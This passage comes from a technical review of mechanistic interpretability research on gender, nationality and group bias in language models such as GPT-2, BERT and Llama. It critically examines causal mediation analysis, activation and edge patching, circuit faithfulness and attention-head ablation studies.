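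Neurons in different layers are also not independent, because a change to one coordinate of the residual stream carries over to the same coordinate in later layers unless something overwrites it. Vig and colleagues saw this in their plots as stripes, where neurons with the same index had similar effects in neighbouring layers.

The two tests use different prompts. In one, the model supplies a pronoun, and in the other, it is given the pronoun and must identify whom it refers to. Heads might be less important, or different heads might be important, for "The nurse said that". The two results therefore may not combine into a single explanation in which the profession's embedding contains the association and heads in the middle layers apply it to the pronoun.

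### Do neurons amplify each other?

Vig and colleagues compare the sum of the indirect effects of all neurons, each changed alone, with the effect of changing them all at once. In GPT-2 small, the sum is 4.0 and the joint effect is 112.3, so they conclude that neurons "combine synergistically". For attention heads on WinoBias, the sum and the joint effect differ by only 0.7% to 11.3%, and they conclude that heads work mostly independently.

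The effects are based on ratios, which multiply when combined, and this can make independent components look synergistic. As an illustration that isn't from the paper, suppose ten components each multiply the ratio of "he" to "she" by 1.6, whatever the others do. Each has a separate effect of 0.6, and the ten effects sum to 6. Together they multiply the ratio by $1.6^{10}$, or about 110, so their joint effect is about 109. That looks like strong synergy, but on the log-odds scale each component adds 0.47 and the ten together add 4.7, with no interaction.

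Epidemiologists also face this problem. *Measuring additive interaction using odds ratios* distinguishes between interaction on an additive scale and on a multiplicative scale. Two risk factors interact on the additive scale if their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects, and on the multiplicative scale if it differs from the product. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* adds that if two factors both cause an outcome, one will modify the other's effect on at least one of the scales. An interaction on one scale is therefore weak evidence that two causes work together.

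When effects are small, adding them gives nearly the same result as multiplying them. If ten components each multiply the ratio by 1.02, their individual effects sum to 0.20 and their joint effect is 0.22. The total effect for GPT-2 small on WinoBias is only 0.25, so its heads would look nearly additive on either scale. Differences in effect size between the two sets of prompts may explain much of the contrast between independent heads and synergistic neurons.

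We can check whether compounding could explain the whole gap for neurons by calculating the largest joint effect it allows. If components multiply the ratio independently and their separate effects sum to $S$, the joint effect is at most $e^S - 1$. It approaches this limit when many components each have a small effect.

| Model | Sum of separate effects | Joint effect | Limit from compounding alone |
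|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 distil | 6.8 | 130.9 | 897 |
| GPT-2 small | 4.0 | 112.3 | 54 |
| GPT-2 medium | 3.5 | 116.0 | 32 |
| GPT-2 large | 2.1 | 96.9 | 7 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.9 | 225.2 | 17 |

Compounding could easily produce the joint effect in the distilled model. It could not in the other four if every prompt behaved like the average one, but prompts vary a lot, and those with large sums raise the average limit disproportionately. If half the prompts had a sum of 2 and half a sum of 6, the average sum would be 4, but the limits would be 6 and 402, which average 204. However, the residual stream passes the same change through several layers, so the sum of separate effects probably counts some of it more than once. Correcting for this would widen the gap and strengthen the case for real synergy. The averages can't settle whether the synergy is real, which would require comparing the separate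 and joint effects on the log-odds scale for each prompt.

The paper's Appendix F repeats several analyses with three other measures, including one that uses the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities. Under these measures, Vig and colleagues found "less absolute sparsity" but the same relative pattern. The appendix covers total effects and the indirect effects of heads and neurons, but it doesn't compare the sum of the neuron effects with their joint effect, so it doesn't answer the objection.

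Studies of other tasks give some reason to expect less synergy on a log scale. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected groups of 12 feed-forward neurons in three small models and tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. The prompts were two-step questions, such as one with the intermediate step "Simba" and the answer "Scar". Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with those from the question about the intermediate step, and measured the effect on the difference between the two answers' logits. The effect of a subset was somewhat smaller than the sum of its neurons' individual effects, with slopes of about 0.8, and only 22 of 2,112 pairs of neurons interacted noticeably. Vig and colleagues tested different units and intervened at an earlier word instead of the last token, so this result doesn't refute their claim.

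*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) found that the joint direct effect of ten neurons on the logits was equal to the sum of their separate direct effects. This result is almost mathematically guaranteed, because direct effects on logits add up apart from the final rescaling, as *The Hydra Effect* (2023) also notes. Indirect effects are not guaranteed to add up in this way.

The choice of scale also affects results outside this dispute. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that the last word of a question's subject looked much more important when measured by probability than by logit difference.

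### When direct and indirect effects add up

The total effect does not always equal the sum of the direct and indirect effects. Pearl gives the example of a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a drug that works only in combination with aspirin. The drug does nothing without aspirin, so the natural direct effect is zero. If aspirin alone also does nothing, the natural indirect effect is zero too. The total effect is not zero, because treatment leads the patient to take both, and together they cure the patient.

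The sum works when the mediator's change has the same effect whether or not the patient takes the drug. For the nurse prompt, this condition is

$$y_{\text{man}} - y_{\text{man},\,z(\text{nurse})} = y_{\text{nurse},\,z(\text{man})} - y_{\text{nurse}}$$

The left side is the effect of changing the component when the prompt says "man", and the right side is the effect when the prompt says "nurse". Adding $y_{\text{man},\,z(\text{nurse})} - y_{\text{nurse}}$ to both sides and dividing by $y_{\text{nurse}}$ gives TE = NDE + NIE. Linear models always meet the condition. GPT-2 is far from linear, and Vig and colleagues call it surprising that the sum nearly holds for its attention heads. They plotted the two sides against each other for every head and WinoBias prompt, and the fitted line had a slope of 1.04 and an intercept of 0.00. The fit explained 78% of the variation, so the condition holds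 well on average but less well in individual cases.

Small effects also make a close match between the total effect and the sum of the direct and indirect effects less surprising. If the two routes multiply the ratio independently, the total exceeds the sum by exactly NDE × NIE. With a direct effect of 0.10 and an indirect effect of 0.15, the excess is 0.015, which would be hard to see on a chart. For the invented component in the nurse table, the excess is 61.4 × 0.5, or about 31, a third of the total. *A unified mediation analysis framework for integrative cancer proteogenomics with clinical outcomes* avoids the problem by defining the total effect on the odds scale as the direct effect times the indirect effect. In GPT-2 XL, where the total effect on WinoBias is about 1, a close match is harder to explain by small effects alone.

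In every version of GPT-2 except the distilled one, the indirect effect through all heads together was larger than the direct effect, so in those models most of the effect of changing "she" to "he" runs through attention weights. The rest may come from the pronoun itself, since "he" might make "was caring" less likely no matter whom it refers to. This comparison is uninformative for the Professions neurons, because changing all of them reproduces the total effect by definition and leaves a direct effect of zero.

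### Beyond GPT-2

Vig and colleagues repeated parts of the analysis on five other models. Transformer-XL and XLNet, which they also ran as next-word predictors, showed the same sparse pattern across heads. The masked models (BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa), which fill in blanks, gave mixed results. Such models have no single obvious way to score a continuation of several words, so the researchers tried six. In BERT-large, the effect was concentrated in a few heads under one scoring method but not under another, and the total effect on WinoBias ranged from 0.30 to 0.95. The neuron pattern was weaker in all five models. In most of them, effects declined gradually from layer to layer instead of dropping sharply after the embedding, and in Transformer-XL they rose over the first third of the network. Vig and colleagues say they have no compelling explanation.

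*What Changed?* (Jeoung and Diesner, 2022) used the method to see what debiasing does inside a model. It compared GPT-2 small with two retrained versions, one trained on text with the gendered words swapped and the other trained with more dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Over four templates, the total effect fell from 2.87 to 2.05 with swapped text and to 1.86 with dropout. The largest changes were in the embedding and the first layer. The strongest heads were in layer 0 in the original model, but in layers 1 and 5 in the version trained on swapped text.

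After further training to detect toxic comments, the total effect dropped to 0.12. Jeoung and Diesner suggest that such training may itself reduce bias, but it seems more likely that the model now hardly distinguishes "engineer" from "woman", which is what an effect near zero means. A model with no stereotypes that still knew a woman is "she" would have a sizeable total effect, as the nurse calculation shows, whereas GPT-2 small with random weights also scored 0.12, though on more templates. The measures also disagree on the dropout version, which had a lower total effect than the original but a slightly worse CrowS-Pairs score, 57.6 against 56.9.

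*Images Speak Louder than Words* (Weng, Gao and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to GLIP, a model that finds objects in images from a list of names. Its bias score adds up, over all objects, the difference between how often the model wrongly reports the object in pictures of men and in pictures of women. On one dataset the score was 1.43, compared with 0.28 for two random halves of the men's pictures. Masking the people in the images lowered the score by 33%, while replacing "man" and "woman" with "person" in the text lowered it by 15%. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that the text was only a list of categories, so it had less to contribute. Changing only the attention heads in the image encoder produced about 53% of the masking effect. Intervening on the image and text encoders together reduced bias by less than the sum of the two separate reductions.

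Researchers look for mediators partly to learn where to intervene. Vig and colleagues hoped their method could guide debiasing. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, using LLaVA-1.5-7B, which answers questions about images. They measured the indirect effect of replacing each layer's activations when the question named the opposite gender, then intervened on six layers to reduce the bias. The correlation between a layer's indirect effect and the reduction in bias was 0.33, which means little with only six layers. Intervening on the layer with the second-largest indirect effect barely reduced the bias, while intervening on some layers in the vision part of the model reduced it substantially even though their indirect effects were small.

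## Tracing paths: activation patching and circuits

Causal mediation analysis identifies components that carry an effect but doesn't show how they are connected. If a feed-forward network in layer 0 and an attention head in layer 9 both affect how the model completes "The nurse said that", the head may be using what the network added to the residual stream, or the two may work separately. To distinguish these cases, researchers extended the method from components to the connections between them.

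The basic step, activation patching, has had several names. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) lists causal mediation analysis, interchange interventions and causal tracing as versions of it.

### Clean, corrupted and patched runs

Activation patching uses the same three runs that measure an indirect effect. The clean run is on the original prompt, such as "The nurse said that", and the corrupted run is on the changed one, "The man said that". The patched run is on the nurse prompt again, with one component's activation taken from the corrupted run. If $M$ is a bias measure, such as the logit of "she" minus the logit of "he", the component's effect is

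$$\Delta = M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{clean}}$$

This is the natural indirect effect of Vig and colleagues, with a difference in place of a ratio.

Researchers can also patch in the other direction, by putting a clean activation into the corrupted run. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), this tests whether a component is sufficient for the behaviour, while putting a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can give different results. In one example, a neuron combines information from an attention head and from the words of the prompt. Corrupting any of the three breaks the behaviour, but only the neuron restores it when patched alone.

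### From components to connections

A component's input is the sum of the outputs of all earlier components, so a researcher can corrupt one term of that sum and leave the rest clean. For example, the layer-9 head could receive the layer-0 network's output from the "man" run, while every other component still receives that network's output from the "nurse" run. If the preference for "she" weakens, the connection, or edge, between the network and the head contributes to it. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) uses the term "path patching" for an intervention restricted to one route through the model. A circuit is a set of such edges that is supposed to be enough to produce the behaviour.

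GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, partly because each attention head has separate inputs for its queries, keys and values. An early automated method, ACDC (automated circuit discovery), tests edges one after another and removes those that barely matter, which takes a separate run for each test. Syed and colleagues introduced edge attribution patching (EAP) to avoid this. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, the score is

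$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_v M$$

where $z_u$ is the output of $u$ in the clean run, $z'_u$ is its output in the corrupted run, and $\nabla_v M$ is the gradient, or how fast the measure changes as the input to $v$ changes. The score is a straight-line estimate of what patching the edge would do. Two forward passes and one backward pass produce the estimates for every edge at once, although they can be far from the true effects.

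One source of error is a measure that is flat at the clean prompt. If a model gives "she" a probability of 99.9%, a small change to an edge hardly affects it, so the gradient is close to zero even if replacing the whole activation would make "he" more likely. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, reduce this problem with integrated gradients. Their version, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over $m$ blends of the two prompts' token embeddings, $e$ (clean) and $e'$ (corrupted):

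$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v M\!\left(e' + \tfrac{k}{m}(e - e')\right)$$

They use five blends, which makes the method about five times slower than EAP.

### How much of the behaviour a circuit reproduces

After scoring the edges, the researcher keeps those with the largest scores, positive or negative, and checks whether they suffice. The model runs on the clean prompt, but every edge outside the circuit carries its corrupted activation. Faithfulness compares the result, $M_{\text{circuit}}$, with the full model's results on the two prompts:

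$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{M_{\text{circuit}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}}{M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A value of 1 means the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour, and 0 means it does no better than having no circuit.

Hanna and colleagues tested this on 986 prompts like "The nurse said that" in GPT-2 small. Circuits with at most 1,000 edges, about 3% of the total, reached a faithfulness above 0.8. This is weaker evidence of localisation than it looks, because a circuit could score that well while losing nearly all of the stereotypical preference. Most of the faithfulness scale reflects what the model does with "man" and "woman", which replaced the profession in the corrupted prompts. The average logit difference in favour of the stereotypical pronoun was 0.88 on the clean prompts and −3.22 on the corrupted ones. A circuit with a faithfulness of exactly 0.8 would therefore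 have a difference of −3.22 + 0.8 × 4.10, or about 0.06. It would make the stereotypical pronoun only 1.06 times as likely as the other, compared with 2.4 times in the full model.

Hanna and colleagues also warn against judging circuits by how many components they share. On another task, one EAP circuit contained at least 90% of the components in a circuit researchers had found by hand, yet its faithfulness was 0%.

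### Three searches for the same heads

Around the time EAP appeared, *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias* (Chintam, Beloch and colleagues, 2023) compared three other ways of finding the attention heads responsible for gendered pronouns in GPT-2 small. The study used 5,083 prompts in the style of the Professions set and patched activations at the last word, where the model predicts the pronoun.

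The first method was causal mediation analysis, which they used to select the ten heads with the largest effects. The second was ACDC. The third, their own DiffMask+, learns a number between 0 and 1 for each head that sets how much the corrupted output replaces the clean one. Training rewards a large shift towards the anti-stereotypical pronoun and penalises changing many heads or disturbing other predictions.

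All three methods selected five of the same heads. If each had picked ten of the 144 heads at random, all three would rarely have shared even one. But the methods used the same prompts and the same kind of replacement, so their agreement is only weak evidence that those heads matter for other forms of gender bias.

Most of the selected heads were in the last layers, whereas Vig and colleagues had found the strongest heads in the middle. Chintam and colleagues attribute this difference to the prompts, since the earlier study tested attention heads on coreference sentences. The interventions also differed, with Vig and colleagues changing only the attention weights and Chintam and colleagues replacing each head's whole output. Evidently, the heads that link a given pronoun to a person mostly differ from those that supply a pronoun after "The nurse said that".

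The researchers then retrained different parts of the model on 25,844 sentences with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns. Each of the three bias scores in the table is the share of cases in which the model prefers the stereotypical version, so 0.5 is ideal. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Retrained part | CrowS-Pairs (gender) | WinoBias | Professions | Perplexity |
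|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 23.7 |
| Whole model | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 34.2 |
| Last four attention layers | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 26.7 |
| Ten random heads | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 27.7 |
| Heads from mediation analysis | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 27.6 |
| Heads from DiffMask+ | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 27.8 |

Finding the right heads helped on CrowS-Pairs, where random heads made no difference. On WinoBias, random heads did slightly better than the selected ones. Retraining a few heads did less damage to the model's predictions than retraining everything, but this was equally true of random heads. And after the best of these treatments, the model still preferred the stereotypical pronoun in 81% of the Professions prompts. (The paper reports identical results for the ACDC heads and the mediation heads on every measure, which is odd, because the overlaps it describes imply that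 the two sets differ.)

### Nationality and gender in GPT-2 and Llama-2

In *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025) applied EAP to nationality and gender bias in GPT-2 small, GPT-2 large and Meta's Llama-2 (about 7 billion parameters). The nationality prompts were "Afghan people are so" and "As expected, Afghan people are so", repeated for 224 nationalities. The gender prompts were "The doctor did a mistake, and everyone scolded" and a matching sentence about a miracle and praise, repeated for 320 professions.

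For each prompt, the researchers took the ten most likely next words. A sentiment classifier labelled the nationality completions as positive or negative, and word lists sorted the gender completions into male, female and neutral. The researchers considered two measures. $L_1$ is the probability of positive (or male) words minus that of negative (or female) words, and $L_2$ is the probability of positive (or male) words alone. They also tried two corruptions. One replaced the nationality or profession with a meaningless string like "abc", and the other with a word for which the models showed little bias, "Emirati" or "broadcaster". They chose $L_2$ and the second corruption.

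Chandna and colleagues then removed edges in order of their scores. Removing the top 40% of edges reduced $L_2$ by more than 90% in GPT-2 small and Llama-2, while the same reduction in GPT-2 large required removing 60%. They conclude that the two biases are "highly localized".

Forty percent of a network is hardly a small part of it. If the percentage refers to all edges, as it appears to, it means about 13,000 edges in GPT-2 small and 637,000 in Llama-2. The study has no comparison with random edges, and removing 40% of any model's connections may well destroy most of its behaviour. That would count as a success under $L_2$, which falls whenever positive words become less likely, even if negative words do too. A balanced model would still give positive words a good deal of probability, so a 90% fall does not mean that the model has become neutral.

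Even much smaller circuits can fail to be specific to one task. Hanna and colleagues found a circuit for naming categories, as in "diamonds, and other gems", that contained at most 2,000 edges, or 6% of those in GPT-2 small. It was also moderately faithful on the unrelated nurse prompts. A set of edges more than six times as large could support many behaviours.

The distribution over layers is only slightly better evidence. Chandna and colleagues report that the important edges are mainly in layers 2 to 6 of GPT-2 small, layers 9, 10, 20, 34 and 35 of GPT-2 large, and 14 of the 32 layers of Llama-2 (0 to 11 and 30 to 31). They say their plot shows only layers that each contain more than 20% of the important edges, which cannot be true of 14 layers.

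### Edges that change with the wording

The top edges for nationality and gender hardly overlapped in any of the three models, which Chandna and colleagues interpret as separate circuits for separate biases. But the two nationality prompts also shared few top edges, although they differ only in the words "As expected". If two words can change most of the top edges, the lack of overlap between nationality and gender may come from differences between the sentences rather than the type of bias. The two gender prompts overlapped substantially, perhaps because they have nearly the same structure.

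Sensitivity to wording also appears in tasks unrelated to bias. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, looked for circuits in GPT-2 small that make a verb agree with its subject. The circuits for 1,000 prompts fell into two groups according to the sentence template, with almost no overlap between the groups. Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone could find a complete circuit for a task, because the possible templates are practically unlimited.

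Chandna and colleagues also retrained the models on Shakespeare, which is unrelated to the prompts. They say that this left the bias unchanged, yet the top edges shifted noticeably. Either the model can produce the same bias through different edges, or the method doesn't reliably find the edges that produce it. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) gives reason to take the second possibility seriously. It reports that edge scores vary from prompt to prompt even when researchers measure the effects exactly, and that choosing a fixed number of top edges turns small fluctuations into different circuits. Running the search twice on the unchanged model with different prompts would be a useful control, but Chandna and colleagues don't include one.

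Finally, the researchers corrupted the top 400 edges in GPT-2 small, 1,000 in GPT-2 large and 3,000 in Llama-2, or between 0.1% and 1.2% of each model's edges. They measured the effect on bias and on two unrelated tasks: judging whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable (CoLA) and recognising names of people, places and organisations. Each cell gives the percentage change in bias, CoLA and name recognition, in that order.

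| Prompt | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 large | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality, short | −35.9 / −22.6 / −20.4 | +8.9 / −3.1 / −6.0 | −9.2 / −2.1 / −0.01 |
| Nationality, "As expected" | −30.4 / −18.1 / −12.6 | −71.3 / −4.7 / −3.4 | −35.4 / −0.01 / +0.01 |
| Gender, mistake | −21.9 / −0.7 / −2.7 | −2.9 / −6.4 / −0.2 | −28.8 / −5.7 / −6.3 |
| Gender, miracle | −19.9 / −2.6 / −2.8 | −1.2 / −10.0 / −1.2 | −25.0 / −7.1 / −3.9 |

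These figures are better evidence for partial localisation than the 40% result, since corrupting a small set of edges often changed bias considerably while doing little other harm. But the results are erratic. In GPT-2 large, the same procedure reduced nationality bias by 71% with one wording and increased it by 9% with the other. Chandna and colleagues interpret the losses on the two tests as a sign that bias and general language skills share edges. Without random edges for comparison, we can't tell whether corrupting any 400 edges would have caused the same losses.

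### "Us" and "them" in four models

In *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) added that comparison. They studied whether GPT-2 small, GPT-2 large, Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B complete prompts about "us" more positively than prompts about "them". Their 660 prompts combine 165 identities with four sentence frames, as in "Consider yourself liberals. We are so". They measured $L_1$ and $L_2$ with a list of words that people had rated for happiness.

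All four models' continuations of 30 word pieces were more positive about "us" than about "them". Llama-2 had the largest gap, with average scores of 0.228 for "us" and 0.119 for "them". The next-word results are harder to interpret because the paper defines a higher $L_1$ as more positive but lists higher values for the outgroup than for the ingroup in every model. The outgroup figures may have the opposite sign, but the paper doesn't state this.

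Two results don't show strong localisation, although they appear to. The first is Prama and colleagues' finding that 30 edges "recover a substantial portion" of the bias. When they kept only those edges in GPT-2 small, $L_1$ for "us" differed from the full model's value of 0.277 by 0.168, or 61%. Across the four models and both groups, the difference was 61% to 86% of the full value. The paper doesn't give $L_1$ for the corrupted prompts, so readers can't calculate faithfulness or tell whether keeping 30 edges did better than keeping none.

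The second is a plot in which removing the top 5% of edges lowers the total EAP score by 90% or more in several cases. Removing the edges with the highest scores has to remove much of the total, so the plot shows only how unevenly the scores are distributed. When the researchers patched the top 5% of edges in GPT-2 small and measured the bias itself, it fell by 5.7%.

The random-edge controls are more informative. This table shows the results of patching 1% of edges, either the highest-scoring ones or the same number chosen at random from highly active edges. HellaSwag tests a model's ability to choose a sensible continuation.

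| Model | Edges | Bias | HellaSwag | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | top | −3.2% | −7.0% | 440 |
| | random | −1.6% | −5.5% | 1,576,099 |
| GPT-2 large | top | −14.8% | −23.7% | 2,020 |
| | random | −5.7% | −29.0% | 1,536,265 |
| Llama-2 7B | top | −26.4% | −64.2% | 6,256 |
| | random | −6.3% | −65.6% | 8,023 |
| Llama-3 8B | top | −35.6% | −54.0% | 101,349 |
| | random | −9.9% | −50.4% | 303,301 |

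Patching the top edges reduced bias two to four times as much as patching random ones, so EAP does find edges with more influence on the bias measure. But in both cases the patching damaged GPT-2 so badly that it could no longer predict ordinary text, so the lower bias scores mean little. Random patching raised its perplexity far above 50,257, the value it would have if it guessed evenly among its 50,257 tokens.

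Patching random edges hurt HellaSwag and CoLA scores about as much as patching the edges linked to bias, and it worsened perplexity more. These controls show that this way of patching breaks the model, whichever edges it affects. They don't support Prama and colleagues' more specific conclusion that bias is entangled with general language abilities.

Retraining also changed these circuits, though the effect varied by model. After training on Shakespeare, GPT-2 small kept 92% of its top 300 edges for "us", while Llama-2 kept 2%. After training meant to reduce the bias, GPT-2 small kept 98%. Llama-3 kept none of its edges for "us", but 84% of those for both groups combined. It is hard to think of a mechanism that would change completely for one group but only slightly for the two together, which again suggests that the rankings are unstable.

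### Why the two studies disagree

The studies share three models and the same basic method, but they prefer opposite measures and corruptions and find the important edges in different layers.

| | Chandna and colleagues | Prama and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred measure | $L_2$: positive words only | $L_1$: positive minus negative |
| Preferred corruption | a neutral word ("Emirati", "broadcaster") | a meaningless string ("abc") |
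| Layers, GPT-2 small (0–11) | 2–6 | from 4, peak at 8–9 |
| Layers, GPT-2 large (0–35) | 9, 10, 20, 34, 35 | from 18, peak at 25 |
| Layers, Llama-2 (0–31) | 0–11, 30–31 | 16–23 |

The disagreement about measures may be mostly an artefact of how they were compared. In both studies, the preferred measure was the one for which the circuit's value was closer to the full model's, regardless of how large that value was. In Prama and colleagues' data, $L_2$ starts out larger than $L_1$, so the same proportional error produces a larger absolute gap. As a share of the full value, the error with the "abc" corruption is smaller for $L_2$ in every model except Llama-3, for both "us" and "them". Chandna and colleagues' comparison has a different problem. It lists changes in $L_2$ of up to 1.33, but $L_2$ is a sum of probabilities, which cannot change by more than 1.

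The corruptions matter more, because they determine what information the edges are supposed to carry. Replacing "Afghan" with "Emirati" isolates the difference between two nationalities. Replacing "liberals" with "abc" removes the identity but leaves "We are so" unchanged, so the resulting scores trace the effect of the word "liberals", not the contrast between "us" and "them". Prama and colleagues also tested a corruption that changes "we" to "they", but didn't use it for their main results.

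The studies also seem to have scored different sets of edges. Chandna and colleagues count 1,592,881 edges in Llama-2, with separate query, key and value inputs for each head. Prama and colleagues count 542,257, which matches a graph with a single input per head and no edges within a layer. This fits their description of scoring edges into heads by the heads' value vectors, although their counts for the GPT-2 models include all three inputs. Scoring only the value inputs would miss any edge that changes where a head attends. In GPT-2 small, two of Chandna and colleagues' three strongest edges for male bias were of this kind, running from the word embeddings to the keys and queries of a head in layer 0. Leaving such edges out would shift the results towards later layers.

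Choices like these can reverse a result even when the model and task stay the same. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) searched for the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to work out who receives something. For example, if a sentence mentions Mary and John and then says that John gave a drink to someone, the model should continue with "Mary". Mahale varied seven choices, including the measure and the corruption, and took every option from published software. Of the 7,561 combinations that produced a circuit, 48% placed it mainly in early layers and 44% mainly in late ones. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their edges. The choice of measure influenced the conclusion most, but 59% of pairs still disagreed when the measure was fixed. The task doesn't involve bias, but the results show that Chandna and Prama could have identified different layers because of such choices, even without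 any difference between the biases they studied.

The top-ranked layer can also account for very little of an effect. In *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026) tested TabPFN, a transformer for tables of data rather than a language model. They switched off each of its 12 layers in turn and measured how much less its predictions depended on a person's recorded race. Layer 10 ranked first but accounted for only 1.6% of the effect. Layer 9 accounted for 1.3% and every other layer for 0.4% or less. The effect may be spread across the network, or other layers may compensate when one is missing. Adjusting layer 10's activations nevertheless often reduced the bias, so a layer can be a good place to change a behaviour even if most of that behaviour arises elsewhere.

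## Scoring attention heads and switching them off

Anderson and colleagues ranked TabPFN's layers by switching them off one at a time. Several groups have applied the same idea to the attention heads of language models, hoping to reduce bias without retraining. They give every head a bias score, switch off the highest-scoring heads and measure bias again. Switching a head off usually means setting its output to zero, so it adds nothing to the residual stream.

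Switching a head off is a blunter intervention than patching. When Vig and colleagues gave a head the attention weights it would have had with "he", the head still passed on information from the rest of the sentence. A head with zero output passes on nothing, so the model also loses whatever that head contributed to grammar or to answering the question. If measured bias then falls, the model may have lost a stereotype, or it may just be writing worse text.

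### What the scores measure

The quickest score is a gradient. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Bias A-head?*, multiply each head's output by a mask $m_h$, which is 1 when the head is on and 0 when it is off. They then calculate how fast a bias measure changes with the mask:

$$b_h = \frac{\partial\, |\text{SEAT}|}{\partial m_h}$$

The Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) compares word vectors from the model's last layer. Its score is far from zero when words like "emotional" are closer to feminine words than male-stereotyped words are. If a head's $b_h$ is positive, switching that head off should bring the SEAT score closer to zero.

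In BERT, 45 of the 144 heads had positive scores. Switching off the top three lowered the SEAT score from 1.35 to 1.21, while switching off random heads left it at 1.36. Switching off all 45 did not lower it further and made BERT clearly worse at predicting text.

Choosing heads with SEAT and then testing them with SEAT is circular, so Yang and colleagues ran a second test using the probabilities that BERT gives to "he" and "she". The association of women with arts rather than science fell from 0.97 to 0.33 with 40 heads off. But the association of women with family rather than career started at 1.39, never fell below 1.23, and rose to 1.57 with all 45 heads off. They did not switch off random heads for comparison in this test.

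Switching off each head in turn gives a slower but more direct score. Zayed, Mordido and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness-Aware Structured Pruning in Transformers*, give a model prompts about different groups and have a classifier rate the toxicity of each continuation. Bias is the sum of the groups' distances from the average toxicity. If the continuations score 0.6 for a trans father and 0.8 for a gay father, the average is 0.7 and the bias is 0.2. A head's score is how much this bias falls when the head is off. The method keeps the heads that matter most for predicting text, which were 30% of all heads in five of the six models. Gender bias fell by between 8% (Llama 2) and 39.5% (one of two GPT-Neo models).

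This measure would be zero if both continuations scored 0.8, because it measures only differences between groups. It also shrinks when the model becomes less toxic towards everyone, since halving scores of 0.6 and 0.8 also halves the gap between them. Zayed and colleagues found that heads with high scores for gender tended to have high scores for race, nationality and sexual orientation. These heads may contribute to several biases, or they may just make the model's text more toxic in general.

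The effect of switching off several heads at once isn't the sum of their individual effects, as Zayed and colleagues acknowledge. In *Attention Pruning*, Dasu, Rashid and colleagues (2025) therefore search over combinations of heads, using small networks trained to predict each combination's effect. They report reducing gender bias by up to 40%.

Islam and colleagues first make the stereotype easier to find. They add a new token to the vocabulary and train it on 500 paragraphs about, for example, people who are always late, keeping the rest of the model frozen. They then look for the heads that contribute most to the biased answer when a question contains this token. Their main results combine switching off heads with a prompt telling the model to avoid stereotypes. In Llama-3.1-8B, the prompt alone reduced the average stereotype strength, on a scale from 0 to 3, from 1.49 to 0.83, and switching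 off heads as well reduced it to 0.73.

A separate test without the prompt compares switching off the heads the method selected with switching off the same number of random heads. The last column, calculated from the other three, shows the fall from switching off random heads as a share of the fall from switching off selected heads.

| Model | All heads on | Random heads off | Selected heads off | Random as share of selected |
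|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.49 | 1.22 | 1.14 | 77% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.34 | 1.19 | 0.91 | 35% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 44% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.15 | 1.02 | 0.85 | 43% |
| Mistral-7B | 1.12 | 1.03 | 0.82 | 30% |

Switching off the selected heads worked better than switching off others in every model, so the score captures something relevant. But switching off almost any heads would have produced a good part of the improvement.

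Jahan (2026), in *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads*, scores attention heads using pairs of WinoBias sentences that differ in their pronouns. The score measures how sensitive the model's prediction of the pronoun is to a head's attention weights. It uses only the size of the gradient, so a head that helps to predict pronouns can rank high regardless of the direction of its effect. For each of the top 20 heads, Jahan finds the four directions in which the head's output changes most when "he" becomes "she", and subtracts only the part of the output that lies along them.

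In BERT, the average gap between the probabilities of the two pronouns fell from 46.0 to 19.1 percentage points, and the model got no worse at predicting ordinary text. In GPT-2, the gap fell from 15.3 to 9.8 points and perplexity rose from 71 to 76. Setting the whole heads to zero reduced the GPT-2 gap about as much, to 10.5 points, but raised perplexity to 96. This is good evidence that removing part of a head does less damage than removing all of it. The evidence about stereotypes is weaker, because Jahan used WinoBias to choose the heads, find the directions and test the result, and because both models moved slightly further from the ideal score of 50 on StereoSet. Jahan does not claim a causal explanation, and the study did not test randomly chosen heads for comparison.

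A component can also help a researcher detect a stereotype without doing much to produce one. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* trains a classifier to distinguish stereotypical from anti-stereotypical StereoSet sentences using the outputs of a model's attention heads. It scores each head by its Shapley value, the head's average contribution to the classifier when heads are added in many random orders. It then scores the neurons (here, single coordinates of a head's output) in the top-scoring tenth of heads.

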